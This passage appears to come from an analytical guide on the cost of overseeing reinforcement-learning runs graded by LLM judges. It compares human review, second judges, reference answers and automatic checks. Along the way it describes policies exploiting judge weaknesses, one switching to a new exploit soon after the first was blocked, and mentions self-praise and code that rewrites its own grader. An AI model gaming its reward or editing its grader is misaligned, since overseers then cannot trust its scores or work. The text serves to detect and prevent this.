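Preventing exploitation can be worth far more. If a change to the judge halved the onset probability in the original example, the lowest total cost would fall from $67 to $47 per step. Over 300 steps, that would save almost $5,900, the cost of 98 hours of review. But few repairs are likely to achieve this. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another only 10 to 20 steps later.

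A better judge also reduces the human ratings needed to measure quality. In Kim's example, raising the judge's squared correlation with human ratings from 0.7 to 0.8 would cut the ratings needed from 65 to about 43. At $5 per rating, that saves about $110 per checkpoint, which won't pay for much engineering unless the developer measures many checkpoints or uses expensive experts.

A second judge is often a poor use of money because different judges make overlapping errors, as Kohli's panel showed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that, on at least five of seven sets of graded answers, even the two judges that agreed least agreed with each other more than the best judge agreed with the reference labels. A second judge can also cost more than human review. Scoring 256,000 rollouts at $0.36 each would cost about $92,000, nine times as much as the 2,000 human reviews in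 the original example, though a self-hosted judge at $0.0025 per rollout would cost $640.

When a question has a definite answer, writing a reference answer is a better use of reviewers' time than judging individual rollouts. A verdict on one rollout doesn't establish whether the next is correct, but a reference answer can be used to score all eight rollouts in a group and any later ones for the same prompt. If writing the reference takes 20 minutes and a review takes five, the reference saves time after four rollouts, apart from the short time needed to compare each rollout with it. Ao and colleagues calculate that sharing one reference between two outputs can save nearly half the cost when references are expensive. The saving disappears for stories or open-ended advice, where each output needs its own verdict.

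Automatic checks take the least reviewer time once someone knows what to look for. A reviewer can spend an hour writing a search for self-praise, or a test that catches code rewriting its own grader, and then run it on every rollout. If a check feeds into the reward, the model can learn to exploit it too, so people still need to read some of the rollouts that pass.

Reviewers should spend their first hours in a new loop reading, because nobody can write a check for an exploit until someone has found it. If they keep finding the same exploit, the next hour should go to a check or a repair. If they keep finding new ones, the developer should pause training and fix the judge or the task before paying for more reviews.
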